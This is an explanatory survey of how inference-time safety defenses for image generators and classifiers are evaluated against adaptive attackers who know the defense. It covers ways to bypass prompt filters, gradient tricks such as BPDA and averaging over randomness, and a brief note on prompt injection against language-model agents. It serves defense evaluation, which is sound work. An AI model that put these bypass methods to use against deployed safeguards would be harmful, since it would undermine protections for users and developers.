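# Adaptive attackers against inference-time defenses for generative models

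## How image generators are defended at inference time, and what an adaptive attacker knows

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The people who release these models often want to prevent them from producing certain pictures, such as nudity, gore or close imitations of a living painter's work. They can retrain the model, which is expensive, or add an inference-time defense. This kind of defense acts during generation (on the prompt, its embedding, the denoising steps or the finished image) without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and designs the attack against it, so they can sometimes defeat a defense that works well against other attackers.

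### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the image defenses in this literature protect latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). During training, developers add random noise to images, and the network learns to predict that noise so that it can later remove it. "Latent" means that all of this happens on a compressed version of the image. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* runs the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter" through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and change its weights.

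The prompt first goes to a tokenizer, which splits it into words and pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,408 and pads the list to 77 places. A text encoder (here a network called CLIP) turns each place into a vector of 768 numbers. The rest of the model works from the resulting 77-by-768 table, called the text embedding, and not from the words, so anyone who can feed in an embedding directly bypasses every check on the words.

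Next, a seed number (32 in the notebook) sets the 4 × 64 × 64 block of random noise from which the image is generated. A different seed produces a different otter from the same prompt, and a safeguard that blocks one image may let another through.

Then the denoising begins, in this case 30 steps of it. At each step the denoising network receives the noisy block, the current noise level and the text embedding, and predicts which part of the block is noise. A component called the scheduler subtracts some of the prediction. The text enters through cross-attention layers, which compute

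$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Each location in the image block supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each of the 77 text positions supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The query and key vectors have length $d$. A location whose query matches the key for "otter" takes most of its information from the value for "otter". After the last step, a decoder expands the block in a single pass into a 512 × 512 color image, which has 48 times as many numbers as the block.

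Newer models follow the same sequence but use different components. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a transformer in place of the older models' U-Net network, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes. The number of steps also varies widely. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) used 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 50 for FLUX Dev and 4 for models trained for speed.

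### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, the denoising network follows the prompt rather loosely. Nearly every system of this type therefore exaggerates the prompt's effect with a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two results:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

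Here $z_t$ is the noisy block at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding of the prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the embedding of the empty prompt. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise. The guidance scale is $s$, and $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the prediction that the scheduler uses.

The bracket holds the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the result is the prediction with the prompt, and above 1 the result moves past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt. The otter notebook uses 7.5. If the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the block with the empty prompt and 0.3 with the otter prompt, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, well above both predictions. Ho and Salimans wrote the same formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$,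 so their $w$ equals $s - 1$. One network can make both predictions because training blanks out the prompt at random for some of the examples.

The bracket is useful for defenses because it gives the direction in which a prompt pulls the image. A developer who can compute the pull toward "otter" can push the other way, which is roughly how negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion work. The formula also works for newer models that predict a velocity (the direction from noise to image) instead of noise. However, some fast models are trained to imitate an already guided model and run once per step with no empty-prompt pass, so a defense that needs the difference has to compute it separately. Ziv and Sharif found that in such models the direction is rotated and too long.

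### Four places for a defense

Say that a developer wants a model that never draws otters. The pipeline offers four places to intervene.

The first thing a defense can check is the prompt. A text classifier can score the words and refuse the request before any denoising starts, which takes almost no compute, but its score depends only on the words. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the NSFW Text Classifier on prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that writes strange-looking prompts from a model's internal representation of a concept. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the classifier caught about 26% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

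A defense can also change the text embedding. During sampling, the method in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) estimates the finished image, scores that estimate with a safety function, and shifts the embedding toward a safer result. SAFREE projects the embedding away from directions that represent unwanted concepts.

During the denoising steps, a defense can steer the image or simply stop it. Li and colleagues built a stopping defense called CSTI out of the two passes that guidance already requires. It takes the network's internal activations with the prompt, $H_t^{p}$, and with the empty prompt, $H_t^{\varnothing}$, and subtracts them:

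$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

For each channel of $D_t$ it records the mean and the root mean square over all image locations, at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. After standardizing these statistics and compressing them to 128 numbers, CSTI applies a linear classifier to get a risk score $s_c$. The researchers fitted the classifier on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones. To set the threshold, they compare $s_c$ with the scores $s_i$ of $n = 200$ other harmless prompts:

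$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_c\}}{n + 1}$$

Generation stops if $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.075 or less. With 200 prompts, this means at most 14 scored as high as the new prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, CSTI caught every Ring-A-Bell prompt the researchers tried.

The last place to apply a defense is the finished image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocks images that resemble one of its listed concepts, but only after the model has done all the computation to generate them.

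Some defenses act on both the prompt and the finished image. DiSCO (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) checks the finished image and, if it fails, extends the prompt. It searches through 180 quickly generated candidate images for an added phrase that moves the result toward 25 safe reference images and away from 25 unsafe ones. Concept erasure is a separate family of defenses that usually change the model's weights to try to stop it from producing a concept.

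### Static and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test any of these defenses is with a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts written earlier, usually against another system, which the tester replays on the new defense. Suppose the otter developer installs a keyword filter that tolerates misspellings. If the list consists of misspellings of "otter" that once worked on another company's model, the filter blocks every prompt and gets a perfect score. An adaptive attacker would read the filter's code, see that it only checks for names of the animal, and describe the animal without naming it.

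Running an optimizer does not make an attack adaptive either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) criticizes evaluations of language-model defenses for taking a generic attack algorithm from earlier work and running it on a small budget, without adapting it to the defense. Such an algorithm may optimize for the wrong thing. In the otter case, it might keep making the picture more otter-like when the only obstacle was the keyword filter.

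*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses for language-model agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Fixed attack strings rarely succeeded against several of the defenses, but attacks adapted to those defenses succeeded in up to 50% of cases.

### What the attacker can see

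An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defense. With white-box access, the attacker sees the weights, the code and the gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access further by whether the system also reveals its probability scores. For diffusion models, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, add a gray-box level, where the attacker can extract the intermediate result of each denoising step but not the weights. They call black-box access the hardest setting for an attacker and the most realistic one, and they note that white-box conditions are common in the open-source community. Users of an open-weight image model normally have white-box access because they have the whole pipeline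 on disk.

A black-box attacker can be adaptive by reading the paper that describes the defense and then probing the website that uses it, while a white-box attacker who follows gradients through the image generator without accounting for the filter in front of it is not adaptive. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall et al., 2023) lists access to the weights and knowledge of the erasure method as two separate assumptions about the attacker.

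Results tables often don't make clear what the attacker knew about the defense. Zhang and colleagues describe two of their four main attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion, as white-box, which accurately describes how the prompts were originally produced. But the comparison reuses those released prompts, 81 and 812 respectively, on every model and defense. They are therefore a static attack set for any defense the original attackers had no access to. The main comparison by Li and colleagues also uses existing prompt collections, so CSTI's perfect score on Ring-A-Bell doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who tries to keep the activation differences small.

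### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that yield the forbidden output, as judged by a stated detector. For a set $Q$ of prompts with one image $x_q$ for each,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the detector flags } x_q\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Because the starting noise is random, one image per prompt gives only an estimate. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, define the underlying quantity as an average over both the prompts and the noise.

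An attack's measured success depends heavily on the detector used to check the images. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), one method of writing attack prompts scored 51% with NudeNet, 12% with Q16 and under 2% with the Stable Diffusion safety filter. The scores differ partly because the detectors look for different things. NudeNet finds exposed body parts, Q16 classifies images as inappropriate in a broader sense, and the safety filter measures closeness to 17 listed concepts. Results can also vary with a single detector, since it reports a confidence and the researcher picks the cutoff. Ziv and Sharif count a NudeNet detection from a confidence of 0.2 upward, whereas *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6. The lower cutoff flags more images, which makes the same defense look worse.

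The number of images per prompt matters as well. Ziv and Sharif generate five images from each prompt with different noise and count a success if any of the five is unsafe, on the grounds that a real attacker can simply try again. If every image has an independent chance $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k .$$

If an attack has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on each image, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five images. But if one prompt in ten always works and the other nine never do, the success rate is 10% whether the attacker generates one image per prompt or five. Testing one image per prompt gives 10% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

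Finally, papers measure attack success differently. *SafeGuider* (2025) uses "attack success rate" for the share of prompts that get past the defense, then multiplies it by the share of those prompts that produce a harmful image. If 20% of prompts get through and half of them work, the combined figure is 10%. The choice of prompts can also change the result considerably. With DiSCO added to Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 46.2% over their four full prompt sets, and 63.1% on a smaller set containing only prompts that had already beaten the undefended model. A reader would learn very little from comparing either figure with one from another paper.

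### Why security research assumes an informed attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply this rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to machine learning. They assume that the attacker knows the defense's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defense rather than the limits of the attacker.

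There are also practical reasons to assume that the attacker knows the defense. Researchers publish their defenses, often with code, and an open-weight release puts the safeguard on the attacker's machine. One informed person can also write down a working method that thousands of uninformed people copy. Most image safeguards have no secret comparable to a cipher's key, because everything that makes them work is in the code and the weights.

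A static attack set gives a fair estimate of how often last year's copied prompts will work this month, but not of how often attacks will work after somebody posts a better method. For a hosted service, one can reasonably argue that most people who try to get around a filter are not experts, so testing against experts exaggerates the everyday problem. With open weights, however, the developer cannot recall the model to repair it once a better method appears.

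Nasr and colleagues assume that an attacker has plentiful but not unlimited computing power. They accept a defense as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone can carry out, as with modern encryption, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

### What a failed attack shows

A robust defense must withstand all attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. One successful attack therefore disproves a claim of robustness, while a failed attempt shows only that a particular attack did not work with the budget and settings used. The tester may have stopped too early, made a programming error or targeted the wrong component. The defense may also produce obfuscated gradients, which make the weakness harder to find by gradient-based optimization but do not remove it.

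Suppose that three attacks on the otter filter succeed on 5%, 12% and 60% of the same set of test cases. The average, about 26%, understates the filter's weakness, because an attacker can use the best method available and succeed on at least 60%. An attacker who tries all three may well do better. The total reaches 77% if the methods succeed on different cases, and stays at 60% if the two weaker methods succeed only where the strongest one does. Adding a fourth attack that succeeds on 2% would lower the average without making the filter any stronger.

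Zhang and colleagues tested SAFREE against four sets of prompts aimed at nudity and found success rates of 4.9%, 22.2%, 33.6% and 52.6%, the highest from Ring-A-Bell. Against RECE, which edits the model's weights, Ring-A-Bell was the weakest of the four at 3.2%, while MMA-Diffusion reached 32.0%. The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the defense, and a tester who chose only Ring-A-Bell because of its record against SAFREE would have measured a success rate against RECE one tenth of MMA-Diffusion's. The four sets contain different prompts, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but each rate is a lower bound for its own set. All the prompts were replayed, so the rates put no upper limit on what an attack designed for SAFREE or RECE would achieve.

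### "Adaptive" in the name of a defense

Some defenses are also called "adaptive," in an unrelated sense. *SP-Guard* (2025) describes its method as "prompt-adaptive" because it estimates how unsafe each prompt is and sets the strength of its safety guidance to match. This makes the defense input-dependent, but it doesn't mean that anyone has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works. If anything, input-dependence gives such an attacker another component to target, since a harmful prompt that the method misjudges as harmless also receives weaker guidance.

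## Image-classifier defenses that failed when attackers targeted them, 2017 to 2020

Before text-to-image models were common, researchers faced the same problem with image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "otter" or "beaver". An attacker can often make a classifier label an otter "beaver" by changing the photo's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. An input designed to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-examined 32 published defenses and detection methods against adversarial examples, and found 30 to be weaker than the original tests had suggested.

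### The largest loss within a bounded change

A classifier's loss $L$ is small when the network gives the true label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the loss as large as possible without exceeding a set size $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the true label. Most studies measure the size of the change by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common bound is 8/255, or about 0.031. Other studies use the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The usual test sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs, a much harder set).

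A linear classifier shows how tiny changes to an image can change its label. A hypothetical one multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 color image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and returns "otter" if the total is positive and "beaver" if it is negative. Suppose an otter photo scores +0.5. The attacker lowers each number with a positive weight by 0.031 and raises each number with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00031, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.95, to −0.45, and the label changes to "beaver". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.017. If the image had only 12 numbers, even the attacker's best changes of this size would move the score by less than 0.004.

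Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They thought deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this explanation, finding that networks are more nonlinear in the attack direction than in a random one, though the attack works whether or not the explanation is correct.

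In a deep network, the gradient gives the best direction, but only for a short distance. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient's signs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

If a step goes past the allowed range, $\Pi$ moves the image back to the edge of that range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together with no outliers, which suggests that PGD usually finds close to the highest loss that a gradient-based attack can reach. But PGD needs a usable gradient, and many of the defenses described below happened to remove it.

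### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven papers meant to detect adversarial examples so that a system could reject them. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first was unaware of the detector and targeted only the classifier. The second knew the type of defense but had to train a substitute on separate data. The third knew the detector's parameters and targeted both the classifier and the detector. The main measure was the average $\ell_2$ distance between the original and altered images, since a defense that forces larger changes offers some protection even if every attack succeeds.

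Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had reported, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of natural images as adversarial.

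Other detectors worked against the unaware attacker but not the informed one. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and it caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's images. The informed attacker succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Even the attacker who had to train a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time.

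When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single function. It keeps the classifier's score $s_j$ for each label $j$ and adds one more output, an alarm $a$:

$$a(x) = \big(1 + d(x)\big)\,\max_j s_j(x)$$

The detector's score $d$ is positive when it flags the image. If the highest label score is 8 and $d$ is 0.5, the alarm output is 12, higher than every label score. If $d$ is −0.5, the alarm output is 4, lower than the highest label score. An ordinary attack that makes "beaver" the highest output of the merged function therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

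The strongest of the ten defenses measured how much a prediction varied when the network randomly switched off some of its units, a technique called dropout. The detector still caught 60% of attacks that used the merged function. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that the defense withstood an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner instead traced the attack's poor results to the variation score, which varied too widely in size for the optimizer to balance against the other terms. They switched to an objective that required many fixed random versions of the network to all return the target label, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. The defense did force the attacker to change the images more. The required distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on the digits, where people could begin to notice the change, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where they still could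 not.

Some apparent differences between natural and adversarial images were specific to the dataset used for testing. One detector worked on MNIST because border pixels in its digit images are almost always black, and typical attacks made them slightly brighter. This difference did not appear on CIFAR-10, and an attacker who knew about the detector could leave the border pixels unchanged.

### Obfuscated gradients

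In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all claimed to have white-box robustness but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not eliminate them. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly.

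**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defense is not smooth. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually does not change the row, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to adjust the pixel.

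The remedy is to run the real defense when computing the output, but to substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Many defenses clean up the image with a step $g$ whose output looks much like its input, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then treat the slope of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

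BPDA works because the attacker needs only a direction that is roughly right over the whole allowed distance, not the exact slope at a point. A staircase is flat almost everywhere, but it rises in the same direction as a ramp laid over it. A network defended only by thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can make $n$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$, compute the gradient of the network's output $f$ under each, and follow the mean:

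$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}$$

If the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The average of 40 draws has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The creators of the random-resizing defense had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%.

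**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense passes the image through a long chain of computations. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, it almost vanishes, and if each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of more than 600 million. Some of these defenses run a loop that pulls the image toward a set of "clean" images. The attacker can write the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and then search over $z$ without differentiating through the loop. BPDA can also help. It reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from a reported 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN, a similar method for digits, was only partly successful, working 45% of the time.

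### Thirteen defenses whose authors knew about adaptive attacks

By 2020 most researchers proposing new defenses had read these criticisms and included an adaptive test of their own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. Three of the defense papers had no adaptive test. The new attacks got around all thirteen defenses. The teams behind twelve of them confirmed the results, and the remaining team did not reply. The sample isn't random, but the paper reports on every defense initially selected.

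The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10. The bound was about 0.031 except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines classifiers that each learn a different two-way split of the labels | 57% | under 5% |
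| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with random other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector for each label | 55% | 37% |

Some of the original tests stopped too early. The attacks on ensemble diversity took only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a second, quite different one reduced accuracy to zero. The original test of Mixup combined several finished attacks, each of which had failed, when it should have averaged the gradients at every step. With that corrected, the defended network was about as accurate as the same network without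 Mixup, which scored 42.5%.

A subtler mistake is to optimize the wrong objective. In asymmetrical adversarial training, the classifier returns the label with the highest detector score, and the original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels. Suppose the correct label, "otter", scores 6 and "beaver" scores 4. Raising both by 3 increases the attack's objective from 4 to 7, but the classifier still returns "otter", which now scores 9. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the target label's score minus the highest score among the other labels as the objective. This difference stays at −2 when both scores rise by 3, and it is positive exactly when the classifier returns the target label. They also tried each wrong label as the target in turn.

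Another detector looked for predictions that shift when someone adds noise to the image. It caught existing attacks because they tended to produce images that were either unusually close to the boundary between two labels or classified with unusually high confidence. A new attack avoided both by matching the network's label scores to those of an ordinary image from another class. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detection rate fell from a reported 71.4% to zero.

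None of this required new technical tools, and Tramèr and colleagues think the remaining problem is one of method. They also warn against treating their attacks as templates, because anyone can build a weak defense that stops a particular known attack. AutoAttack, the best automated tool at the time, was tested on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded against two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

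### What held up

The main survivor was adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimum over the weights of the attacker's maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Madry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples generated with projected gradient descent (PGD), and reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 89% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 version at the 0.031 bound and measured 47%, which supported the claim. The claim was modest, since an attacker could still fool the network on more than half of the images, while a standard network gets about 95% right when nobody attacks it. Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection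 against other kinds of changes. Testing also confirmed the robustness of a related method, cascade adversarial training, but its accuracy was only about 15% at a bound half as large as 0.031.

Adversarial training has to use a strong attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but the training used a weak attack. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Combining adversarial training with k-Winners-Take-All or ME-Net also gave worse results than adversarial training alone, so adding one of these defenses to a good one could weaken it.

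Certified defenses come with a proof that no change to an image below a set size can alter its label, so Athalye and colleagues left two of them out of their study. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) prefer proofs where possible but note that each one normally covers only a specific set of images, not new ones. In 2019 most certified defenses also needed specially designed networks and could guarantee robustness only to small changes, often far smaller than those the best unproven defenses appeared to withstand.

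Many of the defenses that failed ran at inference time, unlike adversarial training, which changes the model's weights. They included detectors and methods that clean, blend or randomly resize the input. Later researchers tried to do better by using more computation at test time, for example to purify inputs with diffusion models.

### The 2019 evaluation rules

Carlini and colleagues used this experience to write a set of rules for evaluating defenses. The first is to state a threat model that covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, precisely enough that an experiment could disprove the claim that the defense is robust. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defense should hold even when the attacker knows how it works, though a defender may keep a value secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Evaluators should then test the whole defense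 with attacks designed for it.

Many of the other rules check the attack for faults. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. If not, the defense is probably hiding the gradient. Thermometer encoding had shown this pattern in its original paper, where images made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. For a randomized defense, the evaluator should fix the randomness and confirm that the attack then succeeds.

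Allowing larger changes to an image should also never raise a defense's accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The error-correcting-code defense had nearly 40% accuracy at that bound, which is impossible against a competent attack. Its creators had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence that the defense did not hide gradients.

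The rules for reporting include giving the accuracy on unaltered images, releasing the code and the trained model, and taking the best attack for each image before averaging. Carlini and colleagues caution that a useless defense could pass every item on their list, and that some of the strongest defenses don't satisfy all of them. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raises the concern that the procedure depends mainly on human experience.

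### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on small changes to images study "toy games" with no link to a specific security problem. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate cropping, a large border or footage filmed from a television screen, so the attacker has no reason to keep the change invisible. Other attackers don't start from a given image, and may be free to submit anything that looks genuine, anything that contains the required content, or anything at all.

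Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change model is "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that tiny changes are easy to define and measure, and that a system that fails against them will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. That argument supports the negative results much better than the positive ones. A filter that invisible changes can defeat is unlikely to stop someone who can crop the picture, but the 47% for adversarial training is weak evidence of how it would perform on the boxing stream. A person using a text-to-image model has even more freedom than the streamer, because they can type any prompt and only the output has to contain the forbidden content.

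## Classifier defenses that compute at test time

Adversarial training fixes a classifier's weights before anyone attacks it, and the finished network handles every image in the same way. Several groups tried instead to do extra work on each image as it arrives. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine of these defenses and found that none was a significant improvement on a good classifier without one. ("Adaptive" in their title means input-dependent.)

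### Cleaning the image or adjusting the model

Croce and colleagues distinguish two designs. Input purification changes the image before it reaches the classifier. AID-Purifier, for example, uses a second network $g$ that scores how likely it is that someone has tampered with an image. At test time it looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes this score as low as possible:

$$\delta^{*} \approx \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_d} g(x+\delta)$$

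It takes ten steps of PGD, the same method that attackers use, and passes the result to the classifier.

Model adaptation changes the network's parameters or activations for each input and leaves the image unchanged. One such defense, closed-loop control, is based on the assumption that an attacked image produces activations that move further from normal with every layer. It compresses and reconstructs the activations at each layer, then adds corrections that reduce the difference between the originals and the reconstructions.

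Researchers had good reasons to expect test-time defenses to help. A fixed classifier has to handle every attack with one set of weights, while a test-time defense can alter the image almost freely or retune the network for it. Similar methods had already made classifiers more reliable on images with ordinary corruption. Purification also works with an existing classifier, and the defender doesn't need to know the type of attack in advance. The slowness of these defenses could even be an advantage if they added more computation for the attacker than for the defender.

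### Nine defenses retested

All nine defenses had published results on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues attacked them with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, mostly on 1,000 test images. Their attacker had white-box access to the classifier and any extra networks, and knew how the defense worked, but could not predict its random numbers. The table gives the percentage of images that each system labeled correctly under attack, and its inference time as a multiple of the classifier's alone.

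| Defense | What it does with each image | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes the image's features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations in each layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| HD | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
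| Anti-adversary | Changes the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Online purification | Changes the image until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step toward images that a second network rates as clean | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | Changes the image to lower a tampering score | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
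| Natural supervision | Changes the image to fit structure learned from natural images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a denoising network | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Closed-loop control is an exception because its bound was only 2/255. Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% by repeating the original test, which had given 50%. They also ran natural supervision on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened that defense.

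The last two accuracy columns matter most. In five cases the classifier was already robust, and adding the defense either made no difference or made it less robust. SODEF's paper reported a gain of about four percentage points over the classifier alone, but the retest found a loss of almost two. Online purification multiplied the inference time by 518 and classified fewer than 4% of images correctly. ADP is the only defense with a large gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but robust classifiers in the same table reach about 60% with no extra computation.

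### How long computations mislead standard attacks

A long computation can unintentionally produce obfuscated gradients. Some steps, such as moving an image back inside an allowed range, may have no usable gradient, and the gradient can vanish or explode over many steps. BPDA usually treats the defense as if it returned the image unchanged, which works well for one light cleaning step but can become less accurate over many steps. Long running times make the problem worse because testers will be tempted to run a short attack when a defense is hundreds of times slower than a classifier.

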